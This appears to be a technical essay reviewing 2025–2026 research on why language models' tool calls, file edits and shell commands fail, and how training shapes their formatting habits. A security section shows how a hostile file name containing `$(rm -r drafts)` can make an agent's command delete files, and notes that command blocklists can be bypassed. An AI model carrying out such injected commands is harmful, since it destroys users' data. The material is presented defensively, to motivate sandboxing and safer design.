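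On the released version of the server, 22 of Kimi K2.6's 36 requests failed, which would have made the model look poor at using tools. In many of those failures, the model had written a call, but the server put it in the field for the model's reasoning. GPT-OSS produced only one call when a task needed several tools, and the newer server didn't fix this.

Most of the remaining server failures involve arguments that contain text resembling a marker. With Gemma 4, an SQL query lost everything from that text onwards, much as a code block ends early when it contains another code fence.

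Most templates first produce text and then convert it to tokens, so a user who types the characters of a marker might create a real one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, avoids this. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a program builds K3's token sequence directly and treats anything from users or tools as ordinary text. But the model writes string arguments without escaping them. According to vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser*, an argument that contains the text of the closing marker is therefore indistinguishable from one that ends there. JSON's backslash escapes prevent this confusion.

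### Seven common mistakes

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents. They include a list of seven tool-call errors from ToolScan, a 2024 benchmark. For the invoice tool, these might look as follows:

| Error | Example | Does an enforced schema prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `fetch_invoice` | Yes |
| Wrong argument name | `id` where the schema has `number` | Yes |
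| Wrong argument type | The number 4071 where the schema requires a string | Yes |
| Invalid format | A missing bracket | Yes, unless the reply hits its length limit |
| Wrong argument value | Invoice 4017 | Only if the schema rules out that value |
| Too few calls | Looking up one of two invoices | Usually not |
| Repeated calls | Looking up the same invoice five times | No |

The last three are harder to fix because each call can be valid by itself, and they matter more in long tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, choose single functions well but do much worse when they have to keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. In the category with several calls, models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared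 with 21 for models that received the tools in an ordinary prompt.

The number of tools matters too, especially for small models. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant tools to two benchmarks until each request had 20. Average accuracy fell from 55.2% to 29.5% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 68.4% to 63.9% for the 7B model. The tasks stayed the same, so these models could have made many of the calls they got wrong if they'd had fewer tools to choose from.

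### The same action behind different tools

A low score for tool use can mean that the model doesn't know what to do, or that it knows but can't express the action through the tools it has. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, separated these possibilities by changing the tools and keeping the tasks the same. The September study gave eleven models 2,748 requests, mostly for household devices, cars and calendars. It used nine kinds of change, shown here for a thermostat tool with a zone, a mode and a temperature:

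| Change | What the model has to use |
|---|---|
| Merge | One tool, `execute`, for all 13 climate functions, with an `operation` argument to select one |
| Split | Separate tools such as `set_thermostat_mode_heat` and `set_thermostat_mode_cool` |
| Nest arguments | One `options` object that contains the three arguments |
| Rename | `climate_set_thermostat`, or a meaningless name such as `fn_1748c5` |
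| Strip descriptions | The same tool without its description |
| Reorder arguments | The same tool with the temperature first |
| Transaction | Five calls: one to begin, one for each argument and one to commit |
| Reference resolution | An extra call that exchanges the zone's name for a code |
| Schema discovery | An extra call to find out which functions exist and what arguments they take |

Software translated every valid call back into the original action, so each version could produce the same results. A run counted as successful only if the model carried out exactly the required actions. If a call didn't fit the schema, the software rejected it with an error message and the model could try again.

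Success still ranged from zero to 97%, depending on the model and the tools. Splitting tools did little harm, even when it produced over ten times as many, but merging them all into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. Transactions and schema discovery were harder still for most older models. The two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points between versions, so the weakness isn't limited to small or old models.

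The researchers then accepted calls that broke the schema but had a plain meaning. If a model called `set_thermostat` directly, for example, the software carried out that action even though the only available tool was `execute`. These are the success rates for five models:

| Model | Original tools | One merged tool | Merged tool, off-schema calls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 7% | 76% |
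| Qwen3 4B | 77% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 36% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | 0% | 2% at most |

Qwen3 30B recovered almost everything it had lost. It had usually chosen the right action but called the function by a name that was only an option inside the merged tool. Its other failures, on nearly a quarter of the requests, also occurred with the original tools, so merging can't have caused them.

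Accepting off-schema calls hardly helped Gemma, because it repeated itself until it ran out of turns and never made a call that the software could interpret. But it scored 79% with the original tools, and 50% with the merged tool when constrained decoding forced its first call to be valid. So Gemma, too, could often do the tasks, and the points recovered by accepting off-schema calls are a minimum estimate of the interface's effect.

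Accepting such calls can also do harm. For Qwen2.5 14B with one merged tool per category, accepting them lowered success by 13 points compared with rejecting them and letting the model try again. Even when the intended action seems clear from the call, it may not be what the user needs, and a retry gives the model a chance to correct it. I'd accept a recognisable name if the call looks up an invoice, but not if it pays one.

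### Enforcement, error messages and simpler tools

The mildest remedy is to show the model a schema. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared three ways of presenting the same tools to a model with 0.5 billion parameters: a prose description, a JSON Schema, and a JSON Schema with detailed error messages. Nothing forced the model to follow the schema. The tasks were software problems, such as finding a fault from log files, with a limit of 3 to 12 steps.

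| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid but unproductive calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about 30%, but the total of invalid and unproductive calls rose from 6.3 to 6.8 per run because the model made more valid calls that brought it no closer to the answer. The last two columns are identical to two decimal places, so the model apparently made no use of the detailed error messages. This March 2026 pilot tested only one very small model on eight tasks, with no successes, so it can't show whether better schemas or error messages would help a capable model finish more tasks.

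Strict enforcement gives clearer gains. Seven-Streams (2026, *feat*) tested it on simple BFCL tasks before the developers of vLLM adopted it for more models in May 2026. For Qwen3.6 35B, calls that matched the schema rose from 91.3% to 100%, and correct calls rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. For the 27B version, correct calls rose from 90% to 94%. Most of the rejected calls were evidently close to right. These tasks involve single calls, though, and enforcement can do much less about a poor ten-step plan.

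The grammar engine uses what Li and colleagues call structural tags, which combine markers, free text and schemas in one description of the output. As with a trigger token, the engine doesn't constrain the model's output until the model opens a tool call. By May 2026, several major servers supported structural tags.

A developer can easily think schema enforcement is on when it isn't. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server always enforces the schema if the request names a function or requires a call. If the model may choose whether to call a tool, as is usual in a chat, the server enforces schemas only when at least one tool has `strict` set to true. Otherwise it extracts calls from whatever the model writes. NVIDIA's *structural tag* explains that if a parser doesn't support structural tags, Dynamo falls back to ordinary parsing without rejecting the request.

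Enforcement can also break a call that would have worked. A vLLM bug fix describes how a required call could lead Kimi K2 to write generic JSON, which Kimi's parser might not recognise because it looks for the model's own markers. Hugging Face's *tool_choice*, a bug report about GLM-5.2 on vLLM, describes a grammar that did not allow special tokens the model normally writes, so a required call ended in a server error or ran until the client timed out. Before enabling enforcement, a developer should test the exact combination of model, parser and server, and set a token limit.

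Liu and colleagues compared enforcement with other remedies on Qwen3 4B. "Forced first call" means that constrained decoding made the first call fit the schema, after which the model could write freely. The last column shows reinforcement learning on seven versions of the tools:

| Tools | No remedy | One-sentence instruction | Forced first call | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | not needed | 77% | 81% |
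| One merged tool | 36% | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 17% | 62% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 52% | 9% | 75% |

For the merged tool, a sentence explaining how to use `execute` helped as much as forcing the first call. For schema discovery, the sentence worked far better than a mask because it included an instruction to ask for the argument names before using them. Training helped most, but only with the kinds of change it had covered.

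Returning an error message takes little effort, and the model can safely retry if the validator rejected the call before the function ran. After a timeout, the payment may already have gone through, so a retry could pay the invoice twice unless the function recognises repeated requests. The message helps only if the model can use it. With the merged tool, 66% of Qwen3 4B's calls were rejected even though it received an error each time. Qwen3.5 27B lost only 1 point from merging in the tests with error messages. On BFCL, where the researchers dropped invalid calls without a message or a retry, the same kind of merging cut its score from 73% to 6%. The tasks differed too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to error messages, but I wouldn't run an agent without them.

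Chen and colleagues use retries differently. Their program splits a long list of tools into up to six groups, and the model tries to answer the request with each group. A validator checks the function name, argument names and types in each attempt. The model then makes its final call with only the tools that passed. This brought Qwen2.5 1.5B from 29.5% back up to 54.6% with 20 tools, but it can take seven model calls to produce one tool call. For a task like looking up an invoice, a larger model might use less computation.

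If the developer controls the tools, it is usually best to simplify them first. Qwen3 4B did better with the original tools and no fix than with the merged tool and either quick fix. The results favour separate functions with clear names, one call per action and only the tools that the current task needs. Descriptions are also worth keeping. Removing them made little difference in the household tasks but lowered Qwen3.5 27B's BFCL score by 23 points. A developer choosing between two designs should try both on real requests. Liu and colleagues found that testing each design on about 100 requests ranked the alternatives nearly as well as using the full set of 2,748.

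## Code edits and shell commands

A schema can require an argument to be a string, but it can't check most of what the string contains. For a coding agent, that string is often a piece of a file or a shell command. An edit tool compares the text with the file character by character, and a shell runs the command immediately, so a missing space or a curly quotation mark can make the edit or command fail or change what it does.

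### One change in four edit formats

An edit format is the notation in which a model states a change to a file so that a program can apply it. Suppose a model has to make `total` round its result in `invoice.py`, shown here with line numbers that aren't part of the file:

```text
 1  import csv
 2
 3  def total(items):
 4      amount = 0
 5      for item in items:
 6          amount += item.price
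 7      return amount
 8
 9  def tax(items):
10      amount = 0
11      for item in items:
12          amount += item.price * 0.2
13      return amount
```

The simplest format is the whole file. The model writes all 13 lines again with line 7 changed, and the program overwrites the old version. This is slow and expensive for a long file, and it tempts models to take a shortcut:

```python
import csv

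def total(items):
    amount = 0
    for item in items:
        amount += item.price
    return round(amount, 2)

# rest of code unchanged
```

A person understands the last line, but a program saves it as a comment, and `tax` disappears. The file is still valid Python, so no error appears until something calls `tax`.

In search and replace, the model gives the old text and the new text:

```text
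<<<<<<< SEARCH
        amount += item.price
    return amount
=======
        amount += item.price
    return round(amount, 2)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

If the model leaves out one of the spaces before `return` in the upper half, an exact search finds nothing. If the search text is too short, it can match several places. `return amount` alone occurs on lines 7 and 13, so a program that takes the first match would get this edit right only by luck. If the task had been to round `tax`, the program would have rounded `total`. The open-source agent OpenCode refuses ambiguous edits. *AT-AT* (2026) reproduces its tool description, which warns the model that an edit fails if the old text is missing or matches several places.

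*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the format can also fail if the source code contains the same characters as its dividing lines. Agents that send the old and new text as two arguments of a tool call avoid this problem.

A unified diff gives both a position and some surrounding text:

```diff
--- invoice.py
+++ invoice.py
@@ -4,7 +4,7 @@
     amount = 0
     for item in items:
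         amount += item.price
-    return amount
+    return round(amount, 2)
 
 def tax(items):
     amount = 0
```

The `@@` line means that the hunk covers seven lines starting at line 4, both before and after the change. GNU `patch` can often apply a hunk even if the line number is wrong, but the model still has to copy six context lines exactly and start every line with the right marker.

A line range is the shortest of the four:

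```json
{"start_line": 7, "end_line": 7, "text": "    return round(amount, 2)"}
```

An edit that identifies its target only by line number contains nothing that a program could compare with the file. Suppose somebody deletes the unused `import csv` after the model has read the file. `return amount` moves up to line 6, and the edit replaces the blank line below it. Python never reaches the new line, so the file runs but the totals stay unrounded. If somebody had added an import instead, the edit would have replaced the body of the loop, and Python would at least have reported an error.

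### How often each format fails

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, use exact string replacement. Others, such as Gemini CLI and Cline, have a similar tool alongside one that writes whole files. Rombaut sees this as a sign that developers independently found exact matching more reliable than line numbers or unified diffs. Aider has 13 edit formats and chooses one to suit the model, while mini-swe-agent has no edit tool and changes files through shell commands. In one mode of Agentless, the edit tool reports success whatever the model sends and applies the edits only later, so the model can't correct a failed match.

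Search and replace can produce the wrong file even when the intended change is correct. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested several edit formats on 97 edits with known answers. Software, rather than a model, wrote each edit in every format and applied it. Search and replace failed in 11 cases, all because the search text occurred more than once and the program changed the first match. Unified diffs got all 97 right but needed 43% more tokens. Longer search texts would have prevented the mistakes, and a program that rejected ambiguous matches would have reported 11 errors instead of changing the wrong text.

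A file may also change between the moment the model reads it and the moment the edit arrives. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, simulated this with 640 edits to 224 Python files, by shifting lines or changing indentation. The correct result was known beforehand, so the study could count edits that applied without an error but in the wrong place:

| Format | Correct | Error reported | Wrong, with no error |
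|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Search and replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Search and replace, fuzzy | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |
| Line range | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

All five got every edit right when the file hadn't changed. The percentages depend on the changes Althoubi chose, and not every change applied to every format. Moving lines can't break an exact search, so its errors must come from changes to the text itself, such as indentation. The zeros also depend on the program refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let it take the first match, about 2% of exact edits landed in the wrong place. A fifth format, which replaces a whole function by name, replaced a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even in unchanged files.

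The 99.1% figure measures the effect of a wrong line number, not how often models get one wrong. Liu found a similar fragility in a format that copies ranges of lines from the old file. Randomly moving each end of a range by up to one line cut the share of correct results from 100% to 15.5%.

To see how well a model can write each format, Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on them. These are average scores on four sets of Python tasks:

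| Format | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with line numbers shown in the source | 37.7% |
| Old and new lines, located by their text | 54.4% |
| Rewritten blocks (BlockDiff) | 56.0% |
| Rewritten functions (FuncDiff) | 57.3% |

The unified diffs did badly here partly because the researchers' program placed edits by line number alone, without the usual check of the surrounding lines. Nearly every patch applied, and many damaged the code. Althoubi used the real `patch` program, which rejected the edits it couldn't place. The notation is also a problem. When Cheng and colleagues located edits by their text but kept the mixture of unchanged, removed and added lines, the score fell from 54.4% to 45.1%.

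BlockDiff and FuncDiff are based on the idea that models have mostly seen complete pieces of code and so find arbitrary fragments hard to write. To prepare the training examples, software parses the code, finds the smallest loop, conditional or function that contains each change, and adds neighbouring blocks until the text is unique in the file. FuncDiff uses only functions and larger units. For the rounding example, it would quote all five lines of `total` and then give the new version. Applying the edit takes only a text search.

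FuncDiff's 0.2-point lead over outputting the whole file is effectively a tie, but it uses fewer output tokens on longer code. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of source code, FuncDiff scored 40.8% with an average of 547 output tokens, against 39.8% and 648 for the whole file. Training the model to pick whichever format was shorter cut the output to 482 tokens with almost the same score. With only a prompt and one example, GPT-5 picked the shorter of BlockDiff and the whole file 56.5% of the time. All of these tasks are small, so they are weak evidence about an agent that edits a 2,000-line file.

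### What a failed edit costs

In a long task, an agent can recover from an edit that fails with an error. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) counted these failures in the logs of agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With ordinary text replacement, GPT-5 had 0.85 failed edits per task and Qwen3 8B had 14.2. The researchers also gave the models tools that find code to read or edit by a name such as `SQLDeleteCompiler.as_sql`. Including the class name makes it less likely that two functions share a name, and the editing tool rejects changes that would break the file's syntax.

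With the new tools, GPT-5's failed edits fell by 88%, but the share of tasks it solved rose only from 66.0% to 67.2%. Evidently it had already been recovering from most of its failures. The main gain was a 19.5% lower cost, partly due to the new reading tool. GPT-5 nano had slightly more failed edits, yet it solved 40.4% of tasks instead of 19.6%, and runs that ended without any usable change fell from 233 to 36. So a failed edit can end the attempt for a weak model, while a strong one mostly loses time and tokens.

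According to *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), edits with a missing search string are more common in tasks that agents fail to solve. This doesn't show that the failed edits caused the outcome, since an agent that misunderstands the code will also misquote it more often.

### Nine attempts to find the same text

Some agents search more loosely to avoid these errors. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes an open-source agent named OpenDev. Its first edit tool tried an exact match and then one that ignored surrounding whitespace, and it still failed often because the model had reconstructed the old text from memory. The current tool tries nine methods and stops at the first that finds a match:

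1. Look for the exact text.
2. Ignore spaces at the ends of lines.
3. Match the first and last lines and compare what lies between. If there are several candidates, the similarity must reach 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Treat any run of whitespace as a single space.
5. Ignore indentation and blank lines.
6. Turn escapes such as `\n` into the characters they stand for.
7. Trim the search text, and extend a partial match to whole lines.
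8. Match the first and last non-empty lines, with a similarity of at least 0.5 for the whole region.
9. Compare trimmed lines one by one throughout the file.

Most of these steps forgive differences in spacing or escapes. Steps 3 and 8 accept different code. Suppose the model confuses two files and asks to replace this block, which `invoice.py` doesn't contain:

```python
    amount = 0
    for item in items:
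        amount += item.discount
    return amount
```

An exact search would report an error, and the model would probably read the file again and notice its mistake. Step 3 finds two blocks with the right first and last lines, one in `total` and one in `tax`. Both have similarity scores far above 0.3, and the one in `total` scores slightly higher, so by Bui's description the tool would overwrite the code in `total`.

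OpenDev also rejects an edit if the file has changed since the model last read it, which prevents most of the accidents that Althoubi simulated. It refuses a match that occurs more than once, and after each edit it reports up to 20 errors from a program that analyses the code. These checks might not catch the overwritten `total`, because the result is unique in the file and valid Python. Trying steps 4 to 7, which are stricter, before step 3 would make the tool a little safer.

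Bui reports that the nine steps resolved the vast majority of failed edits but doesn't say how many edits went in the wrong place. The closest figures are Althoubi's for a different fuzzy method, which misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39% of two-part edits. The rate was higher for two-part edits because each part had less text to match.

Althoubi also built a stricter tool. It accepts a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and the next-best candidate scores at least 0.20 lower, so it would refuse the edit above. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the fuzzy method. The fuzzy method is reasonable in a project with good tests that run after every change. Without such tests, the stricter tool is better, because the model can reread the file in a few seconds after a refusal, while a misplaced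 edit may go unnoticed for months.

### One file name in the shell

A shell command has no old text to match, and a mistake takes effect as soon as the shell runs it. Take a file named `Bob's invoice.pdf` that belongs in a folder named `paid`:

| Command | What the shell does |
|---|---|
| `mv Bob's invoice.pdf paid/` | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes. A script stops with an error, and a terminal waits for more text. |
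| `mv Bob\'s invoice.pdf paid/` | It passes on two names, `Bob's` and `invoice.pdf`. If a different file named `invoice.pdf` exists, `mv` moves that one. |
| `mv "Bob's invoice.pdf" paid/` | It moves the right file. |
| `mv 'Bob'\''s invoice.pdf' paid/` | It moves the right file. |

The last version looks odd, but it's more dependable. The first quotation ends after `Bob`, the backslash makes the next apostrophe an ordinary character, and a new quotation starts after it. Double quotes are easier to read, but the shell still interprets a dollar sign inside them.

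Habits from writing for people can also change what runs:

| What the model writes | What the shell does |
|---|---|
| `mkdir “Bob’s invoices”` | Curly quotes have no special meaning, so it creates two folders, `“Bob’s` and `invoices”`, without an error. |
| `$ mv draft.pdf paid/` | It looks for a program named `$`, which in documentation only marks the prompt, and doesn't find one. |
| `# mv draft.pdf paid/` | It takes the line as a comment, does nothing and reports success. |
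| `rm draft.pdf (the old version)` | It reports a syntax error at the bracket. |
| `rm draft.pdf and the backup` | It also tries to delete files named `and`, `the` and `backup`. |

A code fence has the strangest effect. Suppose an agent passes this whole text to the shell:

````text
```sh
cat notes.txt
```
````

A shell doesn't reject the backticks in a Markdown code fence, because backticks are an old notation for running a command and inserting its output. If a fence labeled `sh` contains `cat notes.txt`, the shell reads the first two backticks as an empty command and the third as the start of another, which continues to the next backtick. It runs `sh`, which starts a second shell, then runs `cat notes.txt`, and then tries to run the file's contents as a command. If `notes.txt` contains only `rm -r drafts`, the shell deletes the `drafts` folder.

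### Commands to paste and commands to run

In a chat window, the command belongs in a code block by itself, with the explanation before or after it, so that the copy button copies only what the person should run. A comment after a `#` is harmless in a script, but it's best to keep it out of the block too. By default, zsh, the standard shell on Macs, treats the words of a comment typed or pasted at the prompt as extra arguments. A person can replace a placeholder such as `your-file.pdf`, enter a password and stop before a step that looks wrong.

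When an agent runs the command, nobody does any of this. The command argument should contain only the command, with real file names, and the explanation should go in the message or a separate field. OpenDev's prompt instructs the model to explain its next step in a sentence or two and call the tool in the same reply. The prompt also forbids commands that wait for typed input, such as `git rebase -i`, and OpenDev itself stops most commands after 60 seconds without output.

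Free text inside a command needs special care. Bui's prompt tells the model to pass commit messages, which describe a change in git, like this:

```sh
git commit -m "$(cat <<'EOF'
Don't charge the $5 fee twice
EOF
)"
```

Because the first `EOF` is in quotation marks, the shell does not interpret the lines that follow. In current versions of bash, the apostrophe and the `$5` therefore reach git unchanged.

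There is very little evidence on how often models write faulty commands. Althoubi tried 42 commands from a Claude model and all were valid, but with so small a sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The main test used 9,930 commands, 1,986 of them valid and the rest containing deliberate errors. A checker examined each command's syntax, whether the program it called existed, and whether that program's help text listed the options used. It caught 95.8% of the faulty commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

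All the false alarms came from the options check, because the checker did not recognize some valid options. The other two checks caught every error of their kind without a false alarm. An agent can therefore safely block a command that fails either of those two and only warn the model about an unfamiliar option. The checks typically take under 3 milliseconds. A command that passes all three can still do the wrong thing. For example, `mv Bob\'s invoice.pdf paid/` passes, but the unescaped space makes `mv` look for two files, `Bob's` and `invoice.pdf`.

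### Why programs shouldn't trust model output

It is a basic rule of software security that a program shouldn't trust text that an outsider can influence. Model output is text of this kind, because models read emails, web pages and files that strangers have written. Suppose somebody sends an invoice with the file name `$(rm -r drafts).pdf`. A model that tries to file it might write:

```sh
mv "$(rm -r drafts).pdf" paid/
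```

The shell runs whatever is inside `$(...)`, even between double quotes, so it deletes the folder before `mv` starts. The command is a valid string with correct syntax, so neither a schema nor Althoubi's syntax check would stop it. The model only had to copy a file name and use the wrong quotes, without obeying any malicious instruction.

If a program needs just one action, it can avoid the shell altogether. The model supplies the file name, and ordinary code passes it to `mv` as a separate argument:

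```python
subprocess.run(["mv", "--", name, "paid/"], check=True)
```

Quotation marks and dollar signs now have no special effect, and the `--` stops `mv` from treating a name that begins with a hyphen as an option. The program should still check that the file is in the expected folder. The same approach works for databases, where the program can send values separately from the query, and for web pages, where it should escape model output before displaying it.

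A coding agent needs to run too many different commands for its developer to list every safe one in advance. OpenDev always blocks certain patterns, such as `sudo` and `rm -rf /`, and can ask the user to approve other commands. A blocklist helps prevent accidents, but an attacker can get around it with a short Python script that deletes the same files without containing any of the forbidden text.

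Running the agent is more reliable in a container, an isolated environment that lets it reach only the files and network connections it needs. Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's survey used Docker containers, and Codex CLI used the operating system's own restrictions. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode ran commands on the user's machine with no isolation, so anyone who uses them on a stranger's code should set up a container first.

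## Does training for human readers make output less exact for machines?

Curly quotes in a shell command and a code fence around a JSON object look right to a person but cause errors in a program. Models may produce both because developers train them mostly on text written for people, and then train them further to please the people who read their answers.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers make the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones.

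The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. Formatted web text gives the base model a tendency to write markup.
2. Post-training strengthens this habit, along with friendly framing, rounding and abbreviation, because raters like them.
3. The habits persist when a program receives the output, so the model makes more errors there than it would have made without preference training.

For a developer, the important question is whether the habits persist in output for programs, and that is also where the evidence is thinnest.

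### Where the Markdown comes from

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that models learn Markdown from sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit, where people write in it. This is plausible, but Freeburg notes that there are no precise public estimates of how much training text contains Markdown.

Freeburg's main claim is that the em dash is a remnant of Markdown that survives in prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. This is conjecture, since the em dash has no role in Markdown's syntax and old books full of dashes could explain the habit equally well. Freeburg admits that the theory is also hard to refute. Under it, many dashes can be explained by Markdown and post-training together, and a lack of dashes by post-training that removed them.

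Freeburg had twelve models write essays, with and without an instruction to use plain prose. The instruction eliminated headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists in eleven models and left very few in Claude Haiku 3.5. Markdown is therefore easy to suppress, at least in essays. Em dashes were more persistent. In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1 wrote 11.5 per 1,000 words without instructions and 3.9 when the prompt prohibited them. An em dash in place of two hyphens in a command, as in `schedule-payment —amount 1249.50`, would stop the program from recognising the option, but essays don't measure how often models make that mistake.

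Freeburg also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model produced 28 Markdown features in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version produced 5 in 9,241. Post-training seems to have reduced this model's use of Markdown, but the comparison is small, and the post-trained model's rate was more than three times higher in Freeburg's main test than in this comparison.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, give nearly the opposite account of the same model family. They cite Meta's report that it removed Markdown from Llama 3's pretraining data, and conclude that the habit of using Markdown comes from fine-tuning. Freeburg's 28 features suggest that some markup remained in that data, or that the base model learned lists from ordinary text. Fine-tuning can produce the habit, since Chen and colleagues used 1,600 examples to raise Baichuan2 13B's score for unprompted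 Markdown from 0.17 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. In one test they replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown:

| Models | Correct identifications | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 73.1% | 20% |
| Four post-trained open models | 77.7% | 25% |
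| The base versions of those four | 38.5% | 25% |

The researchers suggest that base models mostly write plain text. That may be right, but the prompts could explain part of the difference, because the post-trained models were answering requests while the base models were continuing web pages. The test also measures how much the models differ from each other, so four base models that all used bold text equally often would be hard to tell apart too.

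Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence about the cause. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier then told the two apart with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 96.5% without this shared training and 50% for guessing. Imitation alone can therefore pass on much of a model's style, so a habit that one company's raters liked could spread to models whose developers never collected preferences.

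The classifier could identify about half of the answers by chat and post-trained models from the first token alone. ChatGPT, for example, often started with "certainly", and this kind of preamble breaks a JSON parser.

### What raters and reward models prefer

People can't compare every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually train a reward model to give each answer a score. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

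P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in bold text, and raters choose the bold version 60% of the time. The bold version's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. Preference training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty of weight *β* for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the bold version by e^(0.405/*β*), or about 58 when *β* is 0.1. The 60% preference would therefore take a model from using bold text in half its answers to using it in 98% of them.

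Real raters do seem to have such preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 human comparisons of chat answers. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the others, and more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Better answers may also be longer and better organised, so these figures don't prove that people like the formatting itself.

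For automated judges, the researchers ran a controlled test with pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature. These are the percentages of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the feature:

| Judge | Bold | List | Exclamation mark | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
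| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 21.0% |

Most of the five judges scored bold text higher, but three scored an affirmative tone lower. Training a model on scores from one of those three would tend to discourage openings such as "Certainly!".

A reward model can pick up a bias from very little data. When Zhang and colleagues added enough list-favouring pairs to make up 0.7% of the training data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with several reward models. All the resulting models used more bold text and lists than before, including one whose reward model's training data contained neither. The effect was stronger with methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training.

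Leaderboards can reward the same habits. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judges the answers, and many of the top models used these features heavily. The researchers re-ranked eight models with a reward model they had corrected for bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first, while Llama 3 70B fell three. The MDEval benchmark measures unrequested Markdown directly. GPT-4o rewrites each answer in Markdown, and software compares the HTML tags of the two versions. The fewer changes GPT-4o makes to the structure, the higher the score. People who compared the answers on a web page agreed with the scores 84% of the time, excluding ties. A model trained to raise this score would learn to add Markdown when nobody had asked for it.

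A developer can remove much of the bias toward formatting without giving up preference training. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting, and used only the quality score. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. Deleting the pairs with formatted answers worked less well because it removed 57% of the data.

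This evidence doesn't show which answers raters prefer when the request is for bare JSON. They might well choose one without a code fence over one with it, in which case preference training would make the model more exact. The study also didn't test rounding or abbreviation, so the part of the hypothesis about them is mostly a guess.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test. Preference training with a common method, RLOO, lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 59.6 to 47.0 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The answers also grew longer during training, which could by itself break some of those limits. A method that changed the model less kept the original score. Preference training can evidently make a model worse at following precise instructions, but the damage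 depends on how aggressively the developer applies it.

### Copying text exactly

Copying is a good test of exactness because the right output is already in the prompt. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested three models on it and counted only perfect matches. The first figure in each cell is for the model as released, and the second is after supervised fine-tuning on the task:

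| Text to copy | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses, inside JSON | 5.7% / 90.1% | 16.3% / 96.5% | 19.2% / 98.6% |
| Passages from scientific papers | 68.3% / 84.8% | 77.2% / 94.5% | 41.4% / 92.4% |
| Python code | 54.2% / 97.4% | 80.4% / 97.8% | 96.1% / 99.6% |
| Random strings like security keys | 53.6% / 56.0% | 67.2% / 90.0% | 42.8% / 98.0% |

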